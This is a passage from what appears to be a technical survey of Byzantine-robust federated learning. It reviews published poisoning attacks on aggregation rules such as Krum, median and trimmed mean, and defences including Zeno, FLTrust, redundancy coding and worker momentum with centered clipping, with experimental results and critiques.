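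Baruch and colleagues then attacked the robust rules on CIFAR10, using 20% Byzantine clients that shifted their updates by one standard deviation. The percentage falls they report must be relative, since a model that starts at 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points. The last column converts them to approximate accuracies.

| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
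| Averaging | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, where 12 of the 51 clients were Byzantine and the shift was 1.5 standard deviations. Krum did worst because it selected the forged update outright. On CIFAR10, its accuracy fell by a third with just 5% of clients Byzantine. Bulyan's first step can discard honest updates while keeping all the forged ones, so in the MNIST test forged updates could make up nearly half of the input to its second step.

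Averaging did best because it diluted the attack. With 24% of clients shifting by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. A server still cannot rely on averaging, since the attacker could have one client send a huge outlier and use the rest for the hidden attack.

These experiments used larger shifts than the paper's formula allows. For 12 Byzantine clients out of 51, the formula gives a z of about 0.6, so the median would not normally be a forged value placed 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. The trimmed mean was still vulnerable. When it removes forged values from one end, it also removes honest values from the other, which shifts the average of the rest towards the attacker's side.

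The attack resembles the one implicit in Yin and colleagues' lower bound. That attack looked harmless because each client computed its gradient on all its data. In the MNIST test, clients trained on batches of 83 examples, so their updates were much more spread out.

### Inner-product manipulation

Earlier theorems bounded the distance between the server's result and the true gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argued in *Fall of Empires* that direction matters more. A small step lowers the loss only if the server's result has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning the angle between them is below 90°. The true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the server's result can stay within a fixed distance of the gradient and still point the opposite way.

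In the attack by Xie and colleagues, each Byzantine client sends −ε times the mean of the honest gradients, where ε is positive. They illustrate the effect with one-dimensional gradients. In the example for the median, three honest clients report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine clients report −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction. In the example for Krum, six honest clients report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine clients all report −0.1. Krum returns −0.1 because the three identical forged updates are one another's nearest neighbours.

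The best value of ε depends on the aggregation rule. It has to be small against Krum, so that the forged updates stay close to some honest ones. Against the median, forged values can be as large as the attacker likes, provided they lie beyond all the honest values on the wrong side.

Xie and colleagues proved that when Byzantine clients are one short of a majority, they can reverse the expected median once every component of the true gradient is smaller than its standard deviation divided by √(n − f − 1). With 25 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, that threshold is 0.29 standard deviations. With a fixed batch size, the gradient's components eventually fall below the threshold as training approaches a minimum. The earlier proofs remain correct but do not guarantee progress at this stage, which Krum's guarantee already excluded.

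Xie and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier with 25 clients, of whom 12 (48%) were Byzantine in the tests of the median and 11 (44%) in those of Krum. The attack started only after the model had made some progress. They present the accuracies as curves, without a table of final values. The median failed whenever ε was positive and stopped making progress at ε = 0. Krum failed at small values of ε and even at ε = 1, but withstood large ones. Both shares of attackers are close to the maximum the rules tolerate, so the results do not establish how either rule would perform with 10% or 20% Byzantine clients.

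Xie and colleagues also explained why the original tests missed the problem. Yin and colleagues flipped labels, which probably produced bad gradients on both sides of the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues sent the reversed gradient, but made it so large that Krum easily rejects it.

### Attacks optimised against a known rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, let the attacker tailor its updates to the server's aggregation rule. In each round, it works out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then looks for forged updates that move the aggregated parameters as far as possible in the opposite direction.

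Against Krum, the attacker starts from the current global model and moves every parameter by the same amount λ in the wrong direction. The attacker's other clients send near copies so that the forged update has close neighbours. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum selects the forged update. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker sends values for each parameter that lie just beyond the most extreme honest value in the wrong direction.

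An attacker with full knowledge sees every honest update. One with partial knowledge sees only the data and updates of the clients it controls and estimates the rest from them. To attack the median or the trimmed mean, for example, it sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean of its own clients' updates.

Fang and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and gave the clients moderately different data. Two of the datasets were Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing, and CH-MNIST, which contains images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. The table gives the accuracy of neural networks, converted from the error rates in the paper.

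| Dataset | Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Forged, partial knowledge | Forged, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 89% | 90% | 25% | 23% |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 94% | 93% | 86% | 77% |
| MNIST | Median | 94% | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 84% | 84% | 10% | 9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 90% | 88% | 74% | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Median | 91% | 88% | 79% | 71% |
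| CH-MNIST | Krum | 71% | 57% | 27% | 19% |
| CH-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 83% | 63% | 31% | 31% |
| CH-MNIST | Median | 83% | 83% | 43% | 37% |
| Breast cancer records | Krum | 97% | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Breast cancer records | Trimmed mean | 98% | 95% | 86% | 85% |
| Breast cancer records | Median | 97% | 96% | 83% | 82% |

Without an attack, averaging reached 96%, 91%, 91% and 99% accuracy on the four datasets. On CH-MNIST, using Krum instead of averaging would have lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points without an attack and by another 44 under the partial-knowledge attack.

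Knowing the aggregation rule helps the attacker considerably. In a simpler test with logistic regression on MNIST, an attack designed for Krum cut Krum's accuracy from 86% to 30% but the trimmed mean's only from 88% to 85%. An attack designed for the trimmed mean cut its accuracy to 75% and left Krum's at 86%. On MNIST, Fang and colleagues' attacks became effective once more than about 10% to 15% of the clients were Byzantine.

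### Comparison with data poisoning

Label flipping by the same 20 clients did much less damage than forged updates in most of these tests. On CH-MNIST, however, it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points with the trimmed mean and by 14 with Krum.

Fang and colleagues also tried a stronger form of data poisoning, the back-gradient attack, which searches for the training examples that would most damage the finished model. The search is so slow that they restricted the test to 6,000 MNIST images and a logistic regression model. Even then, the search took ten days on one graphics processor to produce 240 poisoned examples.

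Spreading these examples over the 20 Byzantine clients reduced accuracy from 90% to 85% with averaging and by one or two percentage points with Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Forged updates from attackers with partial knowledge reduced accuracy to 46% with averaging, from 77% to 15% with Krum, from 88% to 73% with the trimmed mean and from 87% to 81% with the median.

The two attacks had unequal resources. The poisoned examples made up 4% of the training set, while the forgers controlled 20% of the clients. The test therefore shows that this method of data poisoning was weak at a size the researchers had enough computing power to test, but not how much damage 20 clients could do by poisoning all their data.

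### Honest variety and the attacker's room

When Fang and colleagues trimmed more values from each end on MNIST, the error under attack fell, but the error without an attack rose slightly. They warned that operators might trim less to avoid this rise.

An attacker can also make larger changes without being filtered out when honest updates differ more. Baruch and colleagues attributed the greater damage on CIFAR10 to this, because clients agree less on a harder task. Larger batches and worker momentum, in which each client averages its gradients over several rounds, reduce gradient noise but not the differences caused by clients holding different data. A filter strict enough to exclude the attacker may therefore also exclude clients with rare data, and loosening it to include them admits larger forged changes.

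Later experiments support this account. *Blades* (2022), a benchmark suite for attacks and defences, tested the attack from *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR10 with increasingly heterogeneous client data and found that the heterogeneity considerably affected robustness.

*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports the accuracy of a defence called Grad-BANT, used with compressed updates. When the clients' data changed from identically distributed to strongly heterogeneous, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 84.2% without an attack, and from 82.7% to 66.9% under inner-product manipulation by 70% of the clients. The loss caused by the attack thus grew from 8.3 to 17.3 percentage points. The loss from label flipping grew from 4.8 to 10 points.

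Many defences may have looked stronger than they were because researchers tested them with attacks designed for identically distributed data. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, recalibrated two 2019 attacks, *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation, to the larger spread of honest updates in heterogeneous federations. Both became significantly more effective and often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum, two later attacks that search for the largest change that still fits within the honest spread.

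### Attackers who do not coordinate

Most of these attacks assume that Byzantine clients cooperate. In *A Little Is Enough*, they pool their updates to estimate the spread of honest updates, and in Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum they send nearly identical updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that such coordination is impractical at scale. Coordinating 20% of a million participants would require 200,000 devices to stay in contact, probably through a central command server that defenders could detect or shut down.

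In XFED, each compromised client works alone, without seeing other clients' updates or knowing the server's aggregation rule. It computes an honest update from its own data and adds a perturbation in a direction chosen in advance. It sets the size of the perturbation using only the global models the server has sent it. Mouri and colleagues report that XFED bypassed eight defences across six datasets and did more damage than six earlier attacks.

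XFED's definition of an uncoordinated attack allows some coordination beforehand. The same malware infects every device and gives them all the same objective, so their forged updates can push the model in similar directions without any communication during training. The attacker doesn't need to keep the devices in contact, but still has to infect enough of them, and researchers disagree about whether that is realistic.

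Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that a server with its own small trusted dataset can mitigate such attacks, because it no longer has to judge updates only by comparing them with one another. They object that holding client data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning.

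## Checking updates against trusted data or repeated work, from 2018

A server that only compares updates with one another needs an honest majority, and an attacker can still mislead it by staying within the spread of honest updates. Extra information can remove both limitations. The server can test updates on examples it trusts, or it can have several clients compute the same gradient and compare their answers. Either method can bring the error below the minimum that theorists later proved for servers that see only the updates.

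### Zeno

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, rank updates by how much each one lowers the loss on a few examples held by the server. In each round:

1. The server collects the updates and only then draws a small random test batch, so that attackers cannot tailor their updates to it.
2. It gives each update u the score ℓ(w) − ℓ(w − ηu) − ρ‖u‖², where ℓ is the loss on the test batch, η is the learning rate and ρ is a small constant. The last term penalises long updates.
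3. It averages the n − f̂ updates with the highest scores.

In the six-client example, suppose the Byzantine client sends (1, 1) to avoid detection. Let the test loss be half the squared distance to its minimum, with a gradient of (3, 3) at the current model. With η = 0.1 and a negligible ρ, Zeno gives the forged update a score of 0.59 and the honest updates scores between 0.88 and 3.00. Zeno therefore drops the forged update and recovers the honest mean exactly. Multi-Krum kept the forged update and dropped the honest update (5, 6), which has the highest Zeno score.

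If the sixth client is honest and sends (9, 9), Zeno drops either (1, 2) or (2, 1), which tie for the lowest score. Zeno's squared error is then 0.52, compared with 2 for Multi-Krum with m = 5.

The server judges each update separately, so Zeno can work with a Byzantine majority. It needs only one honest client and an f̂ at least as large as f. For clients with identically distributed data, Xie and colleagues bound the average squared gradient over T rounds by a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus

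2(f̂ − f + 1)(n − f) · σ² / (n − f̂)²

The Zeno paper describes this as convergence as fast as training without faults, but the second term of the bound does not shrink with more rounds. With 20 clients, all honest, that term is 0.1σ² for f̂ = 0, 0.78σ² for f̂ = 4 and 8.1σ² for f̂ = 12. With f̂ = 12 and 12 Byzantine clients, it is only 0.25σ², so the bound is worse when the expected attackers are absent than when they are present. But the bound is loose, since Zeno with f̂ = 0 is plain averaging, which has no such error floor under the same conditions.

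The bound does not depend on the size of the test batch either, and Xie and colleagues conclude that a single example is enough in theory. Their proof wrongly treats the chosen updates as independent of the batch used to rank them. Suppose half of all data points are −9 and half are 11, so the best w is 1, and training is at w = 0. One honest client sends an update that would move w to 0.1, and one Byzantine client sends one that would move it to −0.9. Whenever the server draws −9 as its only test example, the Byzantine update scores higher. The server therefore chooses it in half the rounds, and it moves the model nine times as far as the honest update does.

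Zeno worked with small test batches in experiments by Xie and colleagues, who trained a CIFAR10 classifier with 20 workers, usually with four test examples per round, and reported the results as curves. Without faults and with f̂ = 4, Zeno learned as fast as averaging, while Krum was slightly slower. With 8 workers flipping labels, Zeno performed about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better. When 12 workers sent identical reversed gradients, only Zeno avoided divergence. Zeno still worked with a single test example when 8 workers flipped labels, and larger batches helped only slightly.

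Scoring takes little computation: with 20 workers and four test examples, the server evaluates the loss 84 times per round, which is less work than computing one worker's gradient on its batch of 100. The data requirement is harder to meet, because Xie and colleagues assume that the server can draw test examples from the whole training distribution, even when each worker holds different data. That is possible in their example, volunteer computing, where a coordinator owns the dataset and hands out pieces of it, but a federated server has no such access.

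### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, ask for much less: about 100 clean examples, which the operator collects and labels by hand. The server trains on them as if it were another client and uses its own update, g₀, as a reference:

1. Each client's update gᵢ receives a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
2. The server rescales every gᵢ to the length of g₀.
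3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

An attacker therefore gains nothing by sending a very long update, and an update that points away from g₀ gets no weight. The server does not have to choose f̂. It leaves g₀ out of the average because Cao and colleagues found that including it could make the model worse when the clean set was small or atypical.

In the six-client example with g₀ = (3, 3), the forged update (−45, −45) gets a score of zero and the honest ones score between 0.95 and 1, so the result is (2.94, 2.86). The forged update (1, 1) points in the same direction as g₀, so it gets full weight, but rescaling turns it into (3, 3) and it does no harm.

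If the clean examples are unusual and give g₀ = (3, −2), the honest update (1, 2) gets no weight, while (2, 1) and (4, 2) together get 86% of the weight. The result is (3.09, 1.78), with a squared error of 1.5, even though the four clients left in the average are all honest. A biased clean set can therefore cause error even without an attack.

On one of two versions of MNIST, FLTrust reached 96% accuracy under every attack tested, as high as averaging reached without an attack. Krum's accuracy fell from 90% to 10% under the attack designed for it. FLTrust's accuracy stayed at 96% even when Cao and colleagues adapted the optimised attacks of Fang and colleagues to it and gave the attacker full knowledge of the system and 60% of the clients. Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust works as long as the clean data do not differ too much from the clients' combined data, which operators may find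 hard to ensure. They mention that Google has employees type on Gboard to create clean data, but employees may not write like the keyboard's other users.

The theory depends even more on the clean set. For strongly convex losses, Cao and colleagues prove an error floor proportional to √(d/s₀), where d is the number of parameters and s₀ the number of clean examples. The guarantee covers any number of Byzantine clients, but halving the floor takes four times as many clean examples. With a million parameters and 100 clean examples, √(d/s₀) is 100, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a neural network. The proof also assumes that the clean examples follow the same distribution as the clients' data.

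More clients or more client data would not lower this floor. A server that trained on the clean set alone would have an error of the same order, so the theorem does not show that the clients contribute anything. The experiments suggest that they do, since a model trained on only 100 digits would normally be much less accurate than 96%.

### Grouping clients by loss

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) combines Zeno's test with a way to avoid choosing f̂. The server measures the loss of each client's model on trusted data. It then splits the losses into a low and a high group by k-means clustering, which assigns each loss to the group with the nearer mean. Finally, it averages the models in the low group. The method needs an honest server and one honest client.

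Kritharakis and colleagues sketch a proof for a version that keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data. That loss is no higher than the honest clients' average on the same data, even if a Byzantine client sent the chosen model. If the trusted loss never differs from the true loss by more than δ, the chosen model's true loss exceeds the honest average by at most 2δ. Like Krum, this version loses the noise reduction that averaging provides. The sketch does not cover the averaging they actually use.

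They tested ten clients for 50 rounds, with five clients turning Byzantine in round 15. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

| Rule | CIFAR10, no attack | CIFAR10, label flipping | CIFAR10, reversed updates | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss clustering | 67.0 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Averaging | 67.3 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 98.4 | 36.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 66.4 | 33.2 | 1.7 | 98.4 | 34.7 |
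| Median | 66.4 | 33.2 | 2.3 | 98.4 | 41.3 |
| Krum | 60.3 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 97.6 | 48.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.6 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 98.5 | 49.8 |

The test conditions favour loss clustering, because half the clients are Byzantine and none of the older rules has a guarantee at that share. The trimmed mean removed only two values from each end, fewer than the number of attackers. Multi-Krum still matched loss clustering on CIFAR10. Loss clustering had a clear advantage against label flipping on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the poisoned updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did, so Krum and Multi-Krum selected them.

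The trusted set was also large. Kritharakis and colleagues took it from the test images. On CIFAR10 it held about 5,000 images, as many as each client had. The attackers acted independently and did not adapt to the defence.

Clustering always produces two groups unless all the losses are equal, so the server discards some clients even when every client is honest. This lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR10, because all clients drew their data from the same distribution and the remaining clients could make up for the discarded ones. With heterogeneous data, the high-loss group might consist of honest clients whose data the trusted set does not represent. Kritharakis and colleagues leave that case to future work.

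### Raynal and Troncoso's objection

In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue formally that if a server needs good data to recognise bad updates, it may not need the clients at all. They divide robust rules into distance tests, which accept an update if it lies within a threshold δ of some reference, and behaviour tests, which compare its loss or error rate with that of a reference.

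Raynal and Troncoso define two games. In the distinguishing game, a challenger prepares one benign and one malicious update and shows one of them to an evaluator, who has to identify which it is. The evaluator has its own data and may also have side information, such as the other clients' updates. In the learning game, a participant has to produce a model from its own data alone, with a loss within ε of the best possible. They define the participant's learning potential as how much better it would do in this game if it had everyone's data. A server also has a learning potential, since it learns on behalf of its clients.

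The paper's first theorem is that any evaluator that can always win the distinguishing game with a distance test can also win the learning game alone, and so has nothing to learn from others. In the proof sketch, the evaluator searches through possible updates, keeps those its test accepts and assembles a good model from them, with no limit on how long this takes.

An evaluator without a perfect test must accept some harmful updates. Raynal and Troncoso argue that the threshold for accepting updates then limits both learning and harm. An attacker who can move the model by δ in one round can move it by up to τδ in τ rounds. A smaller δ slows the attacker but also shortens the useful steps of honest clients.

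To demonstrate this, they trained MNIST classifiers with 18 honest clients and two attackers. The attackers tried to set all the model's parameters to zero by sending updates that cancel everyone else's. One of the rules tested was self-centred clipping, which clients use in networks without a server. Each client moves the updates it receives closer to its own, until they are within a distance δ. With δ = 0.5, the attack made little progress, but the clients learned nothing in 50 epochs even without an attack. With δ = 5, honest training was fast, but the attack brought the model's parameters close to zero within 50 epochs. When clients set δ from the spread of the updates they received, an attacker could nearly triple δ.

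For behaviour tests, Raynal and Troncoso claim that how well a participant can distinguish updates is proportional to how well it can learn alone. A test is reliable if the evaluator's data represent the whole distribution, and such data are also enough to train a good model. They checked this on MNIST with ten honest participants, giving one of them more data in each successive run. They counted an update as malicious if it failed the test on the complete dataset. With 10% of the training data, the participant wrongly accepted 32% of such updates under one rule and 37% under another. As its data grew, its judgements improved and its learning potential fell. Results were similar for a server in the same role.

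### Testing the argument's assumptions

The first theorem applies only to perfect tests, but a defence can be useful without a perfect test. Robust aggregation theory bounds the error that accepted updates cause, without requiring the server to identify every attacker. The sum τδ also ignores the honest clients' corrections, which stopped the model at w = 6 in the earlier example of an attack that shifts the mean gradient by 1 in every round. Distance tests therefore allow lasting harm, as the hidden attacks of 2019 had already shown, but that harm need not grow with every round.

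The argument about behaviour tests assumes that testing updates takes as much data as learning. It relies on a dataset that represents the distribution for every possible model, but a server tests only the few models it receives. By a standard bound, about 1,340 random examples are enough to estimate the accuracy of 20 given models to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. That number does not depend on how many parameters the models have, whereas the amount of data needed to train a model usually does. FLTrust's results with fewer than 100 examples also suggest that testing takes less data than learning. Raynal and Troncoso did not test FLTrust or Zeno. They left rules that combine distance and behaviour to future work, though they expect the same conflict there.

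Their argument is much stronger when the evaluator lacks a whole category of data. In the MNIST experiment, the participant received the digits one class at a time, and its judgements improved sharply only once it had eight of the ten. A server with no examples of a rare disease can't tell whether an update about that disease is right, even though it has the most to gain from a hospital that treats the disease.

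Some of the experiments are less convincing. Multi-Krum accepted the cancelling attack, although the forged update is as long as the sum of all the others and Krum normally rejects large reversed updates. Raynal and Troncoso do not explain why. In a test on diabetes records, the attacked models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, but their 32% error rate matched the best in the study being reproduced. In a test on steering angles, the attacked models had an error of about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study, but that study had trained for ten times as many epochs. Running the same set-ups without an attack would have shown how much of each result the attack caused. The behaviour experiment had no attackers, and it counted a mistake about a slightly harmful update the same as one about a disastrous update.

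### LiD-FL

The server can also avoid collecting data by asking the clients to do the testing. In 2025, Liu, Shan and colleagues, in *LiD-FL*, presented a method that tolerates a Byzantine majority in this way. The server keeps a list of q models, of which at least one should be good:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random, and the client trains the model on its data.
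2. The server adds the result to the list and sends all q + 1 models to every client.
3. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data. Byzantine clients vote as they like.
4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

The number of models in the list, q, must be at least 1/γ, where γ is the fraction of clients that are honest. If 40% are honest, q must be at least 3. When all honest clients vote for the same one of the four candidates, it gets at least 40% of the votes and cannot come last.

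Training is slow because the server uses only one client's update per round. A round is sure to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens about once in 7.5 rounds with these numbers. Liu and colleagues prove convergence for strongly convex losses and identically distributed data, down to an error floor proportional to q/γ. Adding clients does not reduce the effect of gradient noise on this floor because the server never averages their updates. Every client must also download four models each round to vote.

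Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL with 35 clients, 60% of them Byzantine. A neural network trained on FEMNIST reached 71% to 73% accuracy under six attacks, while averaging, the median and two other rules stayed below 35% in most of those tests. The exception was random noise, where limiting the length of updates gave 78%. With a simpler model under random noise, plain averaging reached 62% and LiD-FL only 55%, which suggests how much accuracy a method can lose by not averaging.

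These figures are for the best model on the final list, measured on all clients' test data. A real client would have to choose from the list using its own data. All the clients' data came from the same distribution, so honest voters had reason to agree. If their data differed, they might vote for different models.

### Repeated computation

A server can easily check an update when another worker has computed the same one. DRACO, a system from 2018, assigns the same gradient to several workers. In its simplest form, 2f + 1 workers compute the gradient of one batch. At least f + 1 of them are honest and return identical answers, so a majority vote recovers the true gradient. The server can then average the recovered gradients of different batches and get the same result as it would without an attack.

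The workers must do extra computation even if all of them are honest. Tolerating 10 Byzantine workers out of 100 requires 21 copies of each gradient, so the 100 workers produce fewer than five different gradients per round.

Exact recovery does not always require copies. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya studied a condition called 2f-redundancy in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021). It holds if every group of n − 2f honest clients has the same best model as all the honest clients together. For example, if all data points lie exactly on the line y = 3x, any client with a non-zero x would find the slope 3 from its own data, and the server can trust an answer that enough clients share.

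Without this redundancy, no aggregation rule can always find the best model. Suppose three clients report averages of 2, 4 and 9, and one of them is lying. If the third client is lying, the best model is 3. If the first is lying, the best model is 6.5. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so no single answer can be right for both.

*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) uses fewer copies and accepts an approximate gradient. It divides the training data into M subsets and gives each device r of them, with overlaps. Each device divides the gradient of each subset it holds by the number of devices that hold that subset, then sends the sum of the results to the server. The server then applies an ordinary robust rule, such as the median.

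Overlap between devices' datasets makes honest messages more alike. For the three honest clients with averages 2, 4 and 9, the median of their separate gradients left an excess loss of 0.5. If each device holds a different pair of these datasets, the messages correspond to averages of 3, 5.5 and 6.5. The median is then 5.5 and the excess loss is 0.125. If every device holds all three datasets, all the messages correspond to an average of 5 and the excess loss is zero.

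Li and colleagues prove the same pattern for general losses. The error floor falls as r/M rises and reaches zero when every device holds the whole dataset. They also tested regression with 1,000 examples and 100 devices, a tenth of them Byzantine. With 40 examples per device, or four copies of each example, the training loss was nearly the same as without an attack. They say an earlier method for exact recovery needs at least 110 examples per device, or 11 copies.

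The theory does not cover this success. The regression test used the median, for which the paper's constants require each device to hold more than 95% of the data, but each device held 4%. Li and colleagues also tried only one attack, in which Byzantine devices reverse their messages.

The MNIST experiment used 100 subsets of images, each containing a single digit, and 20% of the devices were Byzantine. The median without overlapping subsets did worse than plain averaging, while the coded version with ten subsets per device did better than both. The coded version required each device to compute ten times as many gradients and store ten times as much data.

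Li and colleagues suggest using the method in healthcare and finance, but it depends on a server that owns the training data and can hand out copies. A second hospital could repeat the first one's computation only if it had the same patients' records, which federated learning is meant to avoid sharing. Clients may hold similar data by chance, such as common phrases that appear on many phones. Rare data have no duplicates, so the server has nothing to check them against.

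## Worker momentum against gradient noise, 2020–2022

A server without trusted data or repeated computation can still compare what each client sends over many rounds. The early robust rules don't do this, because they treat each round separately. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in *Learning from History* that such rules leave an error floor proportional to the gradient noise. They proposed two remedies, worker momentum and a new aggregation rule called centered clipping.

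### The error floor of memoryless rules

The theorem covers every method whose result stays the same if the senders' names are shuffled within each round. Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean all have this property. For any such method there is a strongly convex problem on which the excess loss stays at or above the order of

(f/n) · σ²/μ

however many rounds the training runs. Here μ is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upwards. Adding clients does not lower this floor if the Byzantine share stays the same.

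The proof constructs two federations that send the server the same messages but have different best models. With 1,000 clients, μ = 1 and σ² of about 1, they could look like this:

- **Honest federation.** In every round, each client reports w − 10 with probability 1% and w otherwise. The average gradient is w − 0.1, so the best model is w = 0.1.
- **Attacked federation.** 940 honest clients always report w, so the best model is w = 0. The other 60 clients are Byzantine. In each round they draw at random how many reports of w − 10 the honest federation would have produced. That many of them send w − 10 and the rest send w.

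In both federations, the server receives about ten reports of w − 10 per round. A memoryless rule cannot distinguish the two federations, so in at least one of them it misses the best model by 0.05 or more. A server that recorded who sent each report could easily distinguish them. After 1,000 rounds, every client in the honest federation would have sent about ten of these reports, whereas in the attacked one, 60 clients would have sent about 167 each and the others none.

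This floor does not contradict the optimal rates of Yin and colleagues, because their setting has no batch noise. If attackers could control a different set of clients in each round, the floor would apply even to methods that keep records. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to stop attackers from changing identities.

### How a running average exposes attackers

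With worker momentum, each client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that average to the server:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

The momentum coefficient β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.9, the latest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. If the true gradient stays the same and the noise is independent between rounds, the variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.01 + 0.0081 + 0.0066 + …, or 1/19. For any β, the sum is (1 − β)/(1 + β).

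The client from the introduction has data points of 1 and 7, and its single-point gradients have a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. With β = 0.9, the running average of these gradients has a variance of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.69. Without momentum, the client would need batches 19 times as large to reduce the noise as much.

Averaging over time reduces the noise in honest workers' messages but not a constant shift like the one in *A Little Is Enough*, so an attacker who still shifts its messages by 3 is now 4.4 standard deviations from the honest mean. To stay as hard to detect as before, it has to reduce the shift to 0.69, which also reduces the damage.

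Clients must do this averaging before the server aggregates. Many ordinary training systems apply momentum on the server instead, but the lower bound still applies to them, because averaging the outputs of a memoryless rule gives the same result when the senders' identities are shuffled.

The running average reacts slowly because it contains old gradients. If the true gradient switches from 1 to −1, the average keeps the wrong sign for six rounds at β = 0.9 and for 68 rounds at β = 0.99, so the learning rate must be small enough that the gradient changes little over that time. Karimireddy and colleagues' convergence theorem sets 1 − β = 8Lη, where η is the learning rate and L bounds how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, so making 1 − β ten times smaller requires a learning rate ten times smaller.

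In the theorem, longer training runs use smaller learning rates and higher momentum, so the noise in the clients' messages tends to zero as T grows. The average squared gradient falls to the order of

√(σ²/T · (1/n + f/n))

and the error floor disappears when all clients draw from the same distribution. With f = 0, this is the optimal rate of ordinary averaging. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, the term in brackets rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so reaching the same error takes about 11 times as many rounds. The algorithm by Alistarh and colleagues for convex losses only doubled the rounds at these numbers, but its analysis assumes that gradient noise never exceeds a fixed limit.

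### Centered clipping

The convergence theorem needs an aggregation rule whose expected squared error is at most a constant times f/n times the spread of the honest messages. Such a rule makes no error when nobody attacks. Krum and the median do not qualify, so Karimireddy and colleagues designed centered clipping:

1. The server starts from a reference point v, usually its result from the previous round.
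2. It computes the difference mᵢ − v for every client's message mᵢ.
3. It shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ.
4. It averages the differences and adds the average to v.

The server can repeat steps 2 to 4 from the new v, but one pass is usually enough. In the six-client example, suppose the previous result was v = (2, 2). The table shows the outcome for three radii, with error measured as squared distance from the honest mean.

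| Radius τ | Result with (−45, −45) forged | Error | Result with (9, 9) honest | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2.03, 2.00) | 1.95 | (2.15, 2.12) | 6.98 |
| 3 | (2.28, 2.21) | 1.14 | (2.99, 2.92) | 2.19 |
| 10 | (1.65, 1.65) | 3.62 | (4, 4) | 0 |

Each client can move the result by at most τ/n, so a small radius τ limits attackers. It also keeps the result close to v, even when all the honest clients' vectors reflect a change in the gradient. With a large radius, the rule approaches plain averaging.

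In theory, the best radius is proportional to the spread of the honest messages divided by √(f/n). When f = 0, the radius is infinite and the rule becomes averaging. The operator needs to know both the share of attackers and the noise to set the radius. The guarantee covers only up to about 10% Byzantine clients, and its constant is 4,000, so it gives little indication of the actual size of the error.

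The radius mattered less in experiments. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier with radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and found that the final accuracy was stable. A radius of 1,000 probably clips very little, which suggests that plain averaging would also have withstood the attacks in this test.

Another test of the rules used MNIST with 16 honest clients, batches of one image, and each digit half as common as the one before. Rules based on the median or geometric median reached at most 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because they ignored gradients from the other eight digits. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

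On CIFAR10 with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine (11 in the inner-product manipulation attack), momentum improved almost every aggregation rule. Centered clipping did best in nearly all the tests and performed nearly as well as training without attackers.

Centered clipping is vulnerable because any client can infer its reference point, the server's last result, from the difference between two successive models. An attacker can then send forged messages that fall within the clipping radius around that point, so the server does not clip them. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that does this. In one set of CIFAR10 tests, it reduced accuracy to between 18% and 58%, depending on the configuration, while bit flipping, a cruder attack, left it between 47% and 82%.

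### Momentum with other robust rules

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault independently found that worker momentum helps existing aggregation rules withstand both *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation. Their work, published in 2021, was experimental and called the technique distributed momentum. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues gave a general theory, the RESAM framework, in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*.

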